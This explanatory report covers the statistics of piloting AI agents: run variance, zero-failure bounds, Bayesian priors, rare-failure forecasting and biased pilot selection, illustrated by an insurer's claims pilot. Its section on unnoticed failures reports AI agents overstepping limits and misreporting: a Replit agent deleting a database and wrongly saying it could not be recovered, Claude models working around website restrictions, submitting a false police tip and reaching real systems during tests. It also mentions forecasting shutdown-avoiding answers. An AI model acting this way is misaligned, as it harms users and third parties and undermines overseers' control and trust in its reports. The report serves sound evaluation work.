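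Ten runs of a single claim also form a cluster. With the variances assumed above, their results have a correlation of 0.02/0.0475, or 0.42, so 200 runs on 20 claims measure the success rate about as precisely as one run on each of 42 independent claims.

Clustering affects the standard error much more on some tests than on others. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests, with and without accounting for clusters. Accounting for them tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It nearly doubled the standard error on a test that sets the same mathematics problems in several languages, and raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

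To make this correction, the insurer has to record what the claims have in common, such as the repair shop or the storm that caused the damage. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters. If all 200 claims followed one hailstorm, the data could not show how results differ between storms, and the formula for independent claims would give too narrow an interval.

### What an average hides

Researchers use three measures to describe how an agent performs over several runs of the same case:

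- pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over the cases. This is the ordinary success rate.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For a case with success probability ρ, it is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.
- pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, which is ρᵏ.

The earlier agent, which is right on 95% of claims and fails only on handwritten invoices, scores 95% on all three measures for any *k*, because retrying a claim gives the same result. An agent with a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any claim scores almost 100% on pass@10 and 60% on pass^10.

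To estimate these measures, a researcher runs each case *n* times and looks at every possible set of *k* runs. If the agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 possible sets of three. All three runs succeed in 35 of these sets, so pass^3 is 29%, and at least one succeeds in 119, so pass@3 is 99%. Cubing the observed rate of 0.7 gives 34% for pass^3, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this shortcut is too high on average. The researcher should also calculate the measure for each case before averaging, because applying the formula to the overall success rate would give the handwriting agent a pass^10 of 60% instead of 95%.

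Two models in the tests by Li and colleagues had nearly the same average but very different patterns of failure.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks passed in no run | 147 | 31 |

A firm that used GPT-6 Astra could try to find out what the 147 tasks had in common and give similar work to its staff. Kimi-K3 completed almost every task at least once, but the firm could rely on it for very few of them. A pilot with one run per task would not have shown this difference between the two models.

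A high pass@k is useful only if the firm can recognize a failed run and try again without harm. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that in 67% of them the agent had changed a record and finished normally, with no error message from the last tool it used. An insurer whose agent failed this way would have no reason to retry the claim, and might already have paid the wrong amount. Since an insurer normally handles each claim once, the number of errors it will make in a year depends on pass@1. The insurer needs pass^k to judge whether customers with identical claims will get the same decision.

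### How much identical runs differ

The average score over a large set of tasks changes little from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the solutions. They combined three models with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the whole set. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points from a single run could therefore be luck. They estimate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

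These figures leave out the variation between tasks, since every run used the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run had used a fresh sample of 500 similar tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. A firm that wants to predict results on new work needs the larger figure.

Results on small groups of tasks are much less stable. In *WatchPoint (2026)*, a study of web development, an agent attempted 980 tasks from 50 projects twice, at temperature zero. For 11.5% of tasks, it passed in one run and failed in the other. Each project had only about 20 tasks, and in the most extreme ones the success rate changed by 25 or 30 percentage points between runs. On one project, the same agent went from 0% to 25%.

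An average can also be steady while many individual results vary. In *AgentLens (2026)*, five runs of the same coding agent scored about 67 out of 100 for overall quality, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet the agent passed 15 of the 32 test items every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The gap between occasional and dependable success is wide on harder work. An agent tested in *ORAgentBench (2026)* on operations research problems, such as planning and scheduling, solved 18 of 32 tasks in one group at least once in three runs, but only 7 every time.

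Small differences early in a run can grow into large ones. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which a model produced the same first 93 fragments of text, then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Longer tasks leave more room for runs to diverge. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench (2026)*, which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

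Removing the randomness from how a model chooses its text does not reliably help an agent solve the same task every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on three small models operating a computer. Two of them then solved more tasks in all three runs, and the third solved fewer. Clearer instructions had a more consistent effect. When the instructions spelled out what the automated check would look for, the share of tasks that a GPT-5-based agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Some of the apparent randomness in a pilot may therefore come from vague instructions, which the firm can correct.

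Variation between runs also makes it hard to choose between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave six combinations of agent software and model the same job, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The study covered only one task, and the ranking might be different on another. Still, a firm that gives two agents three attempts each at a sample job has little basis for preferring the winner.

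### When the wording changes

In full use, customers describe similar accidents in different words, so the insurer also needs to know whether wording affects the agent's results. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, one based on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi-K2, on software problems, data processing and calls to external tools. They paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of runs, across the versions of a task, in which both runs passed or both failed.

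Consistency under these changes was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. Some of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. In *WatchPoint*, two runs with identical instructions agreed on 88.5% of tasks. The comparison is rough because that study used other agents and tasks. Raj and colleagues also tested statistically whether consistency was perfect, but a single disagreement proves it was not, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than its statistical significance.

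Changes to the working environment hurt performance far more. When the Kimi-K2 agent had to fetch the description of a software problem from an issue tracker instead of reading it in its instructions, its consistency fell to 0.61 and it solved only 25% of the problems. When it had to write its tool calls in XML instead of the usual JSON, its success rate dropped to 0.1% because it kept making formatting errors. An insurer could run 200 or 2,000 claims through such an agent in one format and get a narrow confidence interval, but that interval would not apply to claims run in the other format.

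## Why small pilots miss rare and severe failures

In the insurer's pilot, the agent made ten ordinary errors, enough to estimate their rate to within a few percentage points. It had no severe failures, which is encouraging, but 200 claims are far too few to show that such failures are rare enough for the agent to be worth adopting.

### What a clean pilot rules out

Suppose the agent fails severely on a share *p* of claims, and the claims are independent of each other. The probability that *n* claims contain no severe failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate the insurer can't rule out is the one at which a clean pilot would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives

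p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 claims this is 1.49%, or about 740 severe failures in a year of 50,000 claims.

The bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was growing quickly and some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their operations. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

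| True rate of severe failures | Chance that 200 claims contain none | Expected number in a year | Clean claims needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 500 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 50 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 5 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 300,000 |

If the true rate of severe failures is 1 in 1,000 claims, about four in five insurers that ran this 200-claim pilot would see none, and each would then have about 50 in the first year of full use. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an insurer would need to test 30,000 claims without a severe failure. That is 150 pilots of this size, or seven months of the insurer's claims. If one severe failure occurred during that test, the insurer would have to extend it to a total of about 47,000 claims without seeing another.

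### How rare failures can dominate the cost

Suppose a severe failure costs the insurer $100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, severe failures would cost $5 million a year, while the 2,500 ordinary errors, at $92 each, would cost $230,000. Severe failures would make up 2% of errors and 96% of the total cost of errors.

Before counting severe failures, the agent would earn the insurer $150,000 a year at its pilot success rate. One and a half severe failures a year would cancel that gain, so the break-even rate is 3 severe failures per 100,000 claims. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is lower, the insurer would need about 100,000 claims without a severe failure, which would take two years.

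Staff also pay large false claims now and then, so the insurer needs to compare the agent's rate with theirs. If staff make three such payments a year, the agent could average up to 4.5 a year before the insurer lost money by adopting it. The insurer can estimate the staff's rate from past losses, but it has no such history for the agent.

Using the upper bound of 1.5% in the profit calculation would give an expected loss of $74 million a year and lead the insurer to reject almost any agent, however good. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. An expected loss depends on the average of the posterior, and when there are no failures in the data, that average depends heavily on the prior.

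| Prior for the rate of severe failures | Expected rate after 200 clean claims | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 0.50% | $25 million |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for ignorance | 0.25% | $12 million |
| Beta(1, 9,999), as if from one failure in 10,000 claims | 0.0098% | $490,000 |

Statisticians use either of the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible, yet the resulting costs differ by a factor of two. With the last prior, the expected cost before the pilot was $500,000, and 200 clean claims reduced it by only $10,000. The insurer's decision depends almost entirely on what it believed before the pilot, so it needs good reasons for that belief.

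### What safety engineers found about testing

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit runs for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

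Tests can sometimes run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. An insurer can similarly run an agent on old claims as fast as its computers allow. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a claims handler needs 15 minutes to check a claim, checking 30,000 claims takes 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work.

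Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and a system runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without a failure. If the insurer's pilot handled 200 claims cleanly, there would be a 50% chance that the next 200 are clean, and a 0.4% chance that all 50,000 claims in the next year are.

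Correcting faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini show. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and each later correction removes a rarer fault, which takes longer to find and improves reliability less. In tests of one command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so if the insurer corrects the agent's instructions, it can't assume that earlier clean claims still count in the agent's favour.

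Another common idea is to have a second system check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. If an agent proposes a severe failure on 1 in 1,000 claims and a second agent misses 1 in 100 such failures, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 100,000. This is valid only if the agents make mistakes independently, and a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share no ideas, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

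A modest test might not reveal the dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the failure probability at 3 in 100 million per hour, more than 300 times too low.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their earlier paper, because what a firm can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence it can collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they argue that the greater doubt in such tests is whether the simulation and the automatic checking of answers can be trusted. An insurer that uses a language model to check 30,000 test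 claims would have this problem, since the checker might miss the same forgeries as the agent.

### Driverless cars as a comparison

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

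Showing an improvement takes far longer, because the company has to measure a difference between two rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company whose self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement. Demonstrating the same improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles.

Driverless cars have since covered such distances. Waymo, a sister company of Google, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At the 2013 average rates, human drivers would have about 200 reported injuries over that distance, enough to clearly show a reduction of this size, but only about three deaths. Even if no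 one had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths.

A good average also did not rule out failures in unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued service on city streets. Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect when the same software drives them all. A firm that uses one agent for every claim faces the same risk. If the agent tends to misread closed accounts as open, it may pay out on every such account until someone notices, whereas a tired employee may make that mistake on only one.

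### Adding prior evidence

The lesson from driving distances applies to a firm that knows only how many cases went well, Strigini argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's results. Any developer would take many precautions when building a car, he says, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim.

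Ordinary Bayesian methods would require the insurer to state a complete prior for the rate of severe failures. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that nobody knows enough to specify a complete prior, and that when the data contain few or no failures, the result can depend on the invented details. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only prior beliefs the insurer can defend, such as 80% confidence before the pilot that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim the insurer wants to make.

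Let θ be the firm's initial confidence that the agent meets a goal ε, and suppose the firm wants to claim that the rate is at most *p*, a less demanding figure than ε. After *n* clean cases, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates:

1. If the agent meets the goal, it fails at exactly the rate ε. Of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean pilot least likely, so the clean result supports the agent as little as possible.
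2. If the agent misses the goal, its rate is just above *p*. It is then too unreliable for the claim to be true, but is otherwise as likely as possible to pass the pilot.

Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the firm can claim at a minimum:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table below applies the formula to the insurer, using a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

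| Confidence in the goal before the pilot | Confidence in the claim after 200 clean claims | Clean claims needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 2,970 |
| 80% | 83% | 1,570 |
| 90% | 92% | 750 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the required test by three quarters from the 3,000 clean claims needed under the rule of three. The pilot still adds little confidence, at most five percentage points in these examples. One severe failure would lower confidence by far more. Suppose that faults in other systems cause even the best agent to fail severely once in a million claims. If the agent failed severely once in the 200 claims, the confidence of the insurer that started at 90% would fall below 1%.

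The method is only as reliable as the prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops a car, which engineers can verify by conventional means even if they can't verify the machine-learning software that drives the car. An insurer could similarly write an ordinary program that blocks every payment above a certain amount, and test it thoroughly. A vendor's assurance that its agent is safe would not justify 90% confidence.

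Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior changes with the claim, so a method that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. For example, a prior that is cautious about next year's number of failures may be optimistic about the underlying failure rate. The paper also cites earlier work by Salako and Zhao, which found that even small departures from independence can greatly change the result.

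Poor records also create false confidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. If the log contains only the total number of failures, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The insurer should therefore record whether each error was a false claim paid or a valid claim refused.

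### Learning from near misses

A firm can also study near misses, which happen more often than severe failures. In a near miss, a severe failure would have occurred if one circumstance had been different. If near misses occur at a rate *m*, and a fraction *q* of such events become severe, the rate of severe failures is *m* × *q*.

Suppose two of the agent's ten errors were payments on forged invoices, and the insurer lost little because the claims were small. The insurer knows from its records that one claim in 50 is large enough for such a mistake to cost $100,000. The estimated rate of severe failures is then 2/200 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000, which means ten a year. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two near misses, but the 95% interval for the near-miss rate, 0.3% to 3.6%, corresponds to about 3 to 36 severe failures a year, a much narrower range than 0 to 740. The estimate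 also shows that the agent would probably lose money, although the pilot contained no severe failures.

The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to accept a forged invoice on a large claim as on a small one. Fraudsters may forge invoices more carefully for large claims, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of severe failure, including those that come without warning, such as deleted records.

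The fraction *q* is rarely as easy to find as in this example. Developers of driverless cars count how often a human driver takes over, and the number usually falls as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating that trend to support safety claims. The number of take-overs also depends on how readily drivers intervene, and the faults that developers correct may not be the ones that would have killed someone. If an agent's near misses fell by half after a change in its instructions, the insurer could not conclude that severe failures had also fallen by half.

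### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

A single clean run doesn't reveal how close the agent came to failing. If the insurer ran the same claim 1,000 times, it might find that the agent fails severely on it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger number of cases. For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

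ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with *p*. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as the score increases. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, explains why many different distributions have tails of this shape. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test.

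Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 claims and finds that the agent has at least a 0.1% chance of failing severely on the riskiest 1 in 100, and at least a 1% chance on the riskiest 1 in 1,000. On a straight line through these two points, −log *p* shrinks by a third each time the group becomes a ten times smaller share of claims. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 claims would then have at least a 4.6% chance of severe failure, and the riskiest of the year's 50,000 claims would have about a 10% chance.

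The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. They also forecast the highest probability, across different instructions, that a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose an answer that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

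For the insurer, an error of a factor of ten could be the difference between five severe failures a year and 50. But a forecast of that quality is still more informative than a pilot with no failures. The method assumes that the test and full use involve the same kinds of query, so it can't account for a new kind of forgery that criminals invent after the pilot. It also assumes that the line continues beyond the data, which the researchers checked for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

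The method also needs a probability for every case. The researchers could often calculate it directly because they were interested in a specific piece of text. An agent's severe failure usually takes several steps, so the insurer would have to run each claim thousands of times, which adds up to millions of runs. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number. The tester makes an altered model that fails more often, samples from it, and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this technique to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such failure.

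The weights become unstable if the altered model makes some failures much more likely and others hardly more likely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore looks for an altered model that raises the probability of every kind of failure by a similar factor. Both methods concern the text a model produces, not an agent's work with a company's records. They also require access to the model's internal workings or output probabilities, which a firm that rents its model usually doesn't have. For most firms, deliberately testing dangerous cases is a more practical way to look for severe failures.

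### Failures that nobody notices

All these calculations assume that someone recognizes a severe failure when it happens. Some are hard to miss. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the database of an application he was building, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The deletion happened on the ninth day of his experiment, so a one-week trial would have ended before it. Lemkin used the application every day and noticed the loss quickly. The agent's account of the damage was unreliable, since it told him that he could not recover the data, and he then did.

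Other failures leave no trace in the firm's own systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes how its Claude models acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

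In one of these actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Most firms that run a pilot would be less able to find such an error than Anthropic, which develops the model and keeps detailed records of what it does.

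At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test records. In September, after scanning 481 million transcripts, it put the total at four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

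Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that figure is misleading as a failure rate. All four happened in tests that the same partner had built, where the models had been told they were in a simulation. The rate in those tests must have been much higher, and the rate elsewhere may have been lower. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The public learned of the false police tip only from the following month's report. A search for models that reached the internet by mistake would not necessarily find one that misused internet access it was allowed to have.

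The insurer can adjust its bound for imperfect detection. If its staff notice each severe failure with probability *d*, the probability that they notice none in a pilot of *n* claims is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the rule of three becomes 3/(dn). If they notice half of the severe failures, the bound for 200 claims rises from 1.5% to 3%, or about 1,500 severe failures a year. The insurer may discover a large false payment only months later, when an auditor finds it or the same person claims again. A claim that looks clean today is therefore weaker evidence if the agent paid it last week than if it paid it six months ago.

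## How easy tasks and favourable settings inflate pilot results

The intervals and bounds calculated so far apply to claims like those in the pilot. If the year's claims are harder, the agent will make more errors than calculated, and a larger pilot of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Pilots often contain easier work than full use involves, because the people who set them up have good reasons to start where the agent is likely to do well.

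### How firms choose where to try an agent

Suppose the insurer puts a manager in charge of the trial. Connecting the agent to old records takes engineers' time, so she picks a department whose files are digital and complete. Someone has to mark every decision right or wrong, which is quicker when a written rule settles the payment, so she leaves out claims on which experienced handlers might disagree. She also prefers small claims, on which a mistake costs little. The trial means extra work, so she asks for volunteers. The team that volunteers likes new software and probably gives the agent clearer instructions than other teams would.

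An insurer has good reason to pilot an agent on claims with complete files, clear rules and small sums, and doing so fits official advice, such as Singapore's, to choose suitable uses for an agent. But these claims also tend to be easier to handle, so the pilot tests the agent under conditions that many of the insurer's other departments lack.

Staff may also drop claims after the trial has begun. For example, an agent might score 95% after staff set aside 20 of the original 220 claims because documents were missing. If it would have got all 20 wrong, its success rate on the full 220 would be 86%. The time of year also matters because a pilot in June includes no accidents on icy roads.

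### Reweighting the insurer's result

The insurer's pilot consisted of 80% simple claims, 15% medium and 5% hard. Suppose the insurer now sorts last year's 50,000 claims in the same way and finds that 50% were simple, 30% medium and 20% hard. If the agent does as well on each kind as it did in the pilot, its expected success rate in full use is

0.5 × 98.75% + 0.3 × 86.7% + 0.2 × 60% = 87.4%

It would make about 6,300 errors a year instead of 2,500, without having become worse at any kind of claim.

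The difference follows a simple formula. Let wₖ be the share of claims of kind *k* in the pilot, wₖ′ the share in full use and eₖ the agent's error rate on that kind. The overall error rate then rises by

Σₖ (wₖ′ − wₖ) eₖ

| Kind of claim | Share in the pilot | Share in full use | Error rate | Effect on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 50% | 1.25% | −0.4 points |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 13.3% | +2.0 points |
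| Hard | 5% | 20% | 40% | +6.0 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 5.0% in the pilot | +7.6 points |

Under the costs assumed earlier, where the agent breaks even at 92%, the expected gain of $150,000 a year becomes a loss of about $231,000. Giving the agent only the simple claims would still produce a gain, but of about $169,000 instead of $270,000, because there are only 25,000 simple claims, not the 40,000 implied by the pilot's mix.

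The estimate of 87.4% is much less precise than the original 95% because it depends heavily on ten hard claims, and the agent's true success rate on such claims could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If its success rates on simple and medium claims are as observed, that range corresponds to between 4,000 and 9,200 errors a year. Those two rates are also uncertain, and with that included, the overall success rate could be roughly 80% to 95%, so the insurer can't rule out that the agent would be profitable. The pilot's 200 claims provide about as much information about the whole year as 83 claims drawn from it at random.

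Severe failures are even harder to judge. If they happen only on hard claims, only ten of the pilot's 200 claims test for them. Ten claims without a severe failure rule out only rates above 26%, so there could still be up to 2,600 severe failures among the year's 10,000 hard claims. The earlier bound of about 740 a year, based on the whole pilot, holds only if full use has the same mix of easy and hard claims.

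Reweighting also assumes that the claims within each kind are alike. The simple claims in the pilot came from a department with complete files, but files elsewhere may have gaps. If the agent's error rate on simple claims were 3% across the company instead of 1.25%, it would make another 440 errors a year. Changing the weights can't correct this, because the pilot contains no simple claims with incomplete files.

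A difference in the mix of claims can even reverse a comparison between the agent and the staff. Suppose the staff make errors on 1% of simple claims, 10% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, fewer than the agent on every kind. Their success rate across last year's claims was 90.5%, so a manager who compares this with the agent's 95% in the pilot will conclude that the agent is more accurate. But on the pilot's mix of claims, the staff would have scored 96.2%.

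### When users cannot see where a tool fails

The insurer could sort its claims because it already knew which ones were hard for the agent. Many users don't know this in advance. AI systems often handle one task very well and fail at another that looks almost the same, a pattern known as jagged intelligence. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out when someone who can't tell which tasks an AI tool will fail at should adopt it.

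He compares the tool to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI knows the answer to, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 6.8 metres. If she considers anything above 6 metres unsafe, she is right to stay off the bridge, although the engineer's average suggests it is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but she still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

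The full model makes the same argument in four steps:

1. Tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer wanders randomly from one task to the next. The difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them.
2. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points, λ of them per unit of length on average, and interpolates in between. For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, its error has variance σ² = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it averages one sixth of the gap's length.
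3. The average gap has length 1/λ. But long gaps contain more tasks, so a task chosen at random falls in a gap of average length 2/λ. The average error variance is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what a calculation from the average gap would give.
4. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q, and doing without it is worth zero. The parameter *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is high if mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. A user who sees nothing of σ² should adopt the AI only if q ≥ 1/(3λ).

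A user who could see the error variance, σ², for each task would rely on the AI only where σ² is below *q*, and would always gain something from having it. At the adoption threshold, using the AI without this information is worth nothing on average, but by Gans's formula a user who has it gets about a third of the value of an error-free tool. The insurer is in a similar position when it gives the agent only simple claims.

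The doubling in the third step depends on the known points being randomly scattered. The paradox would disappear if the points were evenly spaced, and on the bridge it adds only 36%. The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, regardless of what the AI knows. Developers probably train their models hardest on the work that most customers need, so common tasks would be the best covered and the effect would be weaker. Gans treats the single line of tasks as a simplification and notes that the paradox also arises in spaces with more dimensions.

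An insurer that tests a random sample of its own claims avoids the paradox, because each kind of claim appears as often as in the year's work. It could run into the paradox if it tested one claim of every type on a list, or relied on a vendor's benchmark built in a similar way. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans 2026), a later version of the paper, focuses on this difference between a benchmark's tasks and an organization's own. Its central result is that the loss is greater in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the organization most uses the system for the tasks it handles worst.

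"Most" is relative to the benchmark. The insurer's most common claims in full use are still the simple ones, which the agent handles best. It does worse in full use than in the pilot because medium and hard claims make up a larger share of the year's work than of the test, as in the formula above. Gans recommends that providers report results by category of task, so that organizations can reweight them for their own use. The same model covers whether an organization should audit its own task mix before committing. For the insurer, an audit is clearly worthwhile, since counting last year's claims by kind costs far less than the $231,000 it stands to lose.

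### An energy programme with 111 trials

Opower, an American company, is one of the few organizations that have repeated a trial often enough to show how misleading results from early sites can be. It mails households a two-page letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. Nearly all the utilities that pay for the letters withhold them from a randomly chosen control group, which makes the savings measurable. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyzed 111 of these trials, which covered 8.6 million households.

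The first ten trials included 508,000 households in different parts of the country. Allcott used them to predict the average savings at the next 101 sites, adjusting for measured differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports had put the savings at around 2% of electricity use, so the error was roughly a fifth to a third of that figure. In a national programme, an error of that size would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

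Allcott found several causes:

- Utilities first sent the letters to households that used a lot of electricity. These households had more to cut, so savings fell when the utilities extended the programme to others.
- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more strongly to it.
- For-profit utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to what the utility sent them.

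The first of these most resembles a firm that starts with its most suitable department and then expands. Allcott does not object to starting with the most responsive households, because this gives the best return when a utility can reach only some of its customers or isn't sure that the letters work. But it is a mistake to use those households' results to forecast how everyone else will respond.

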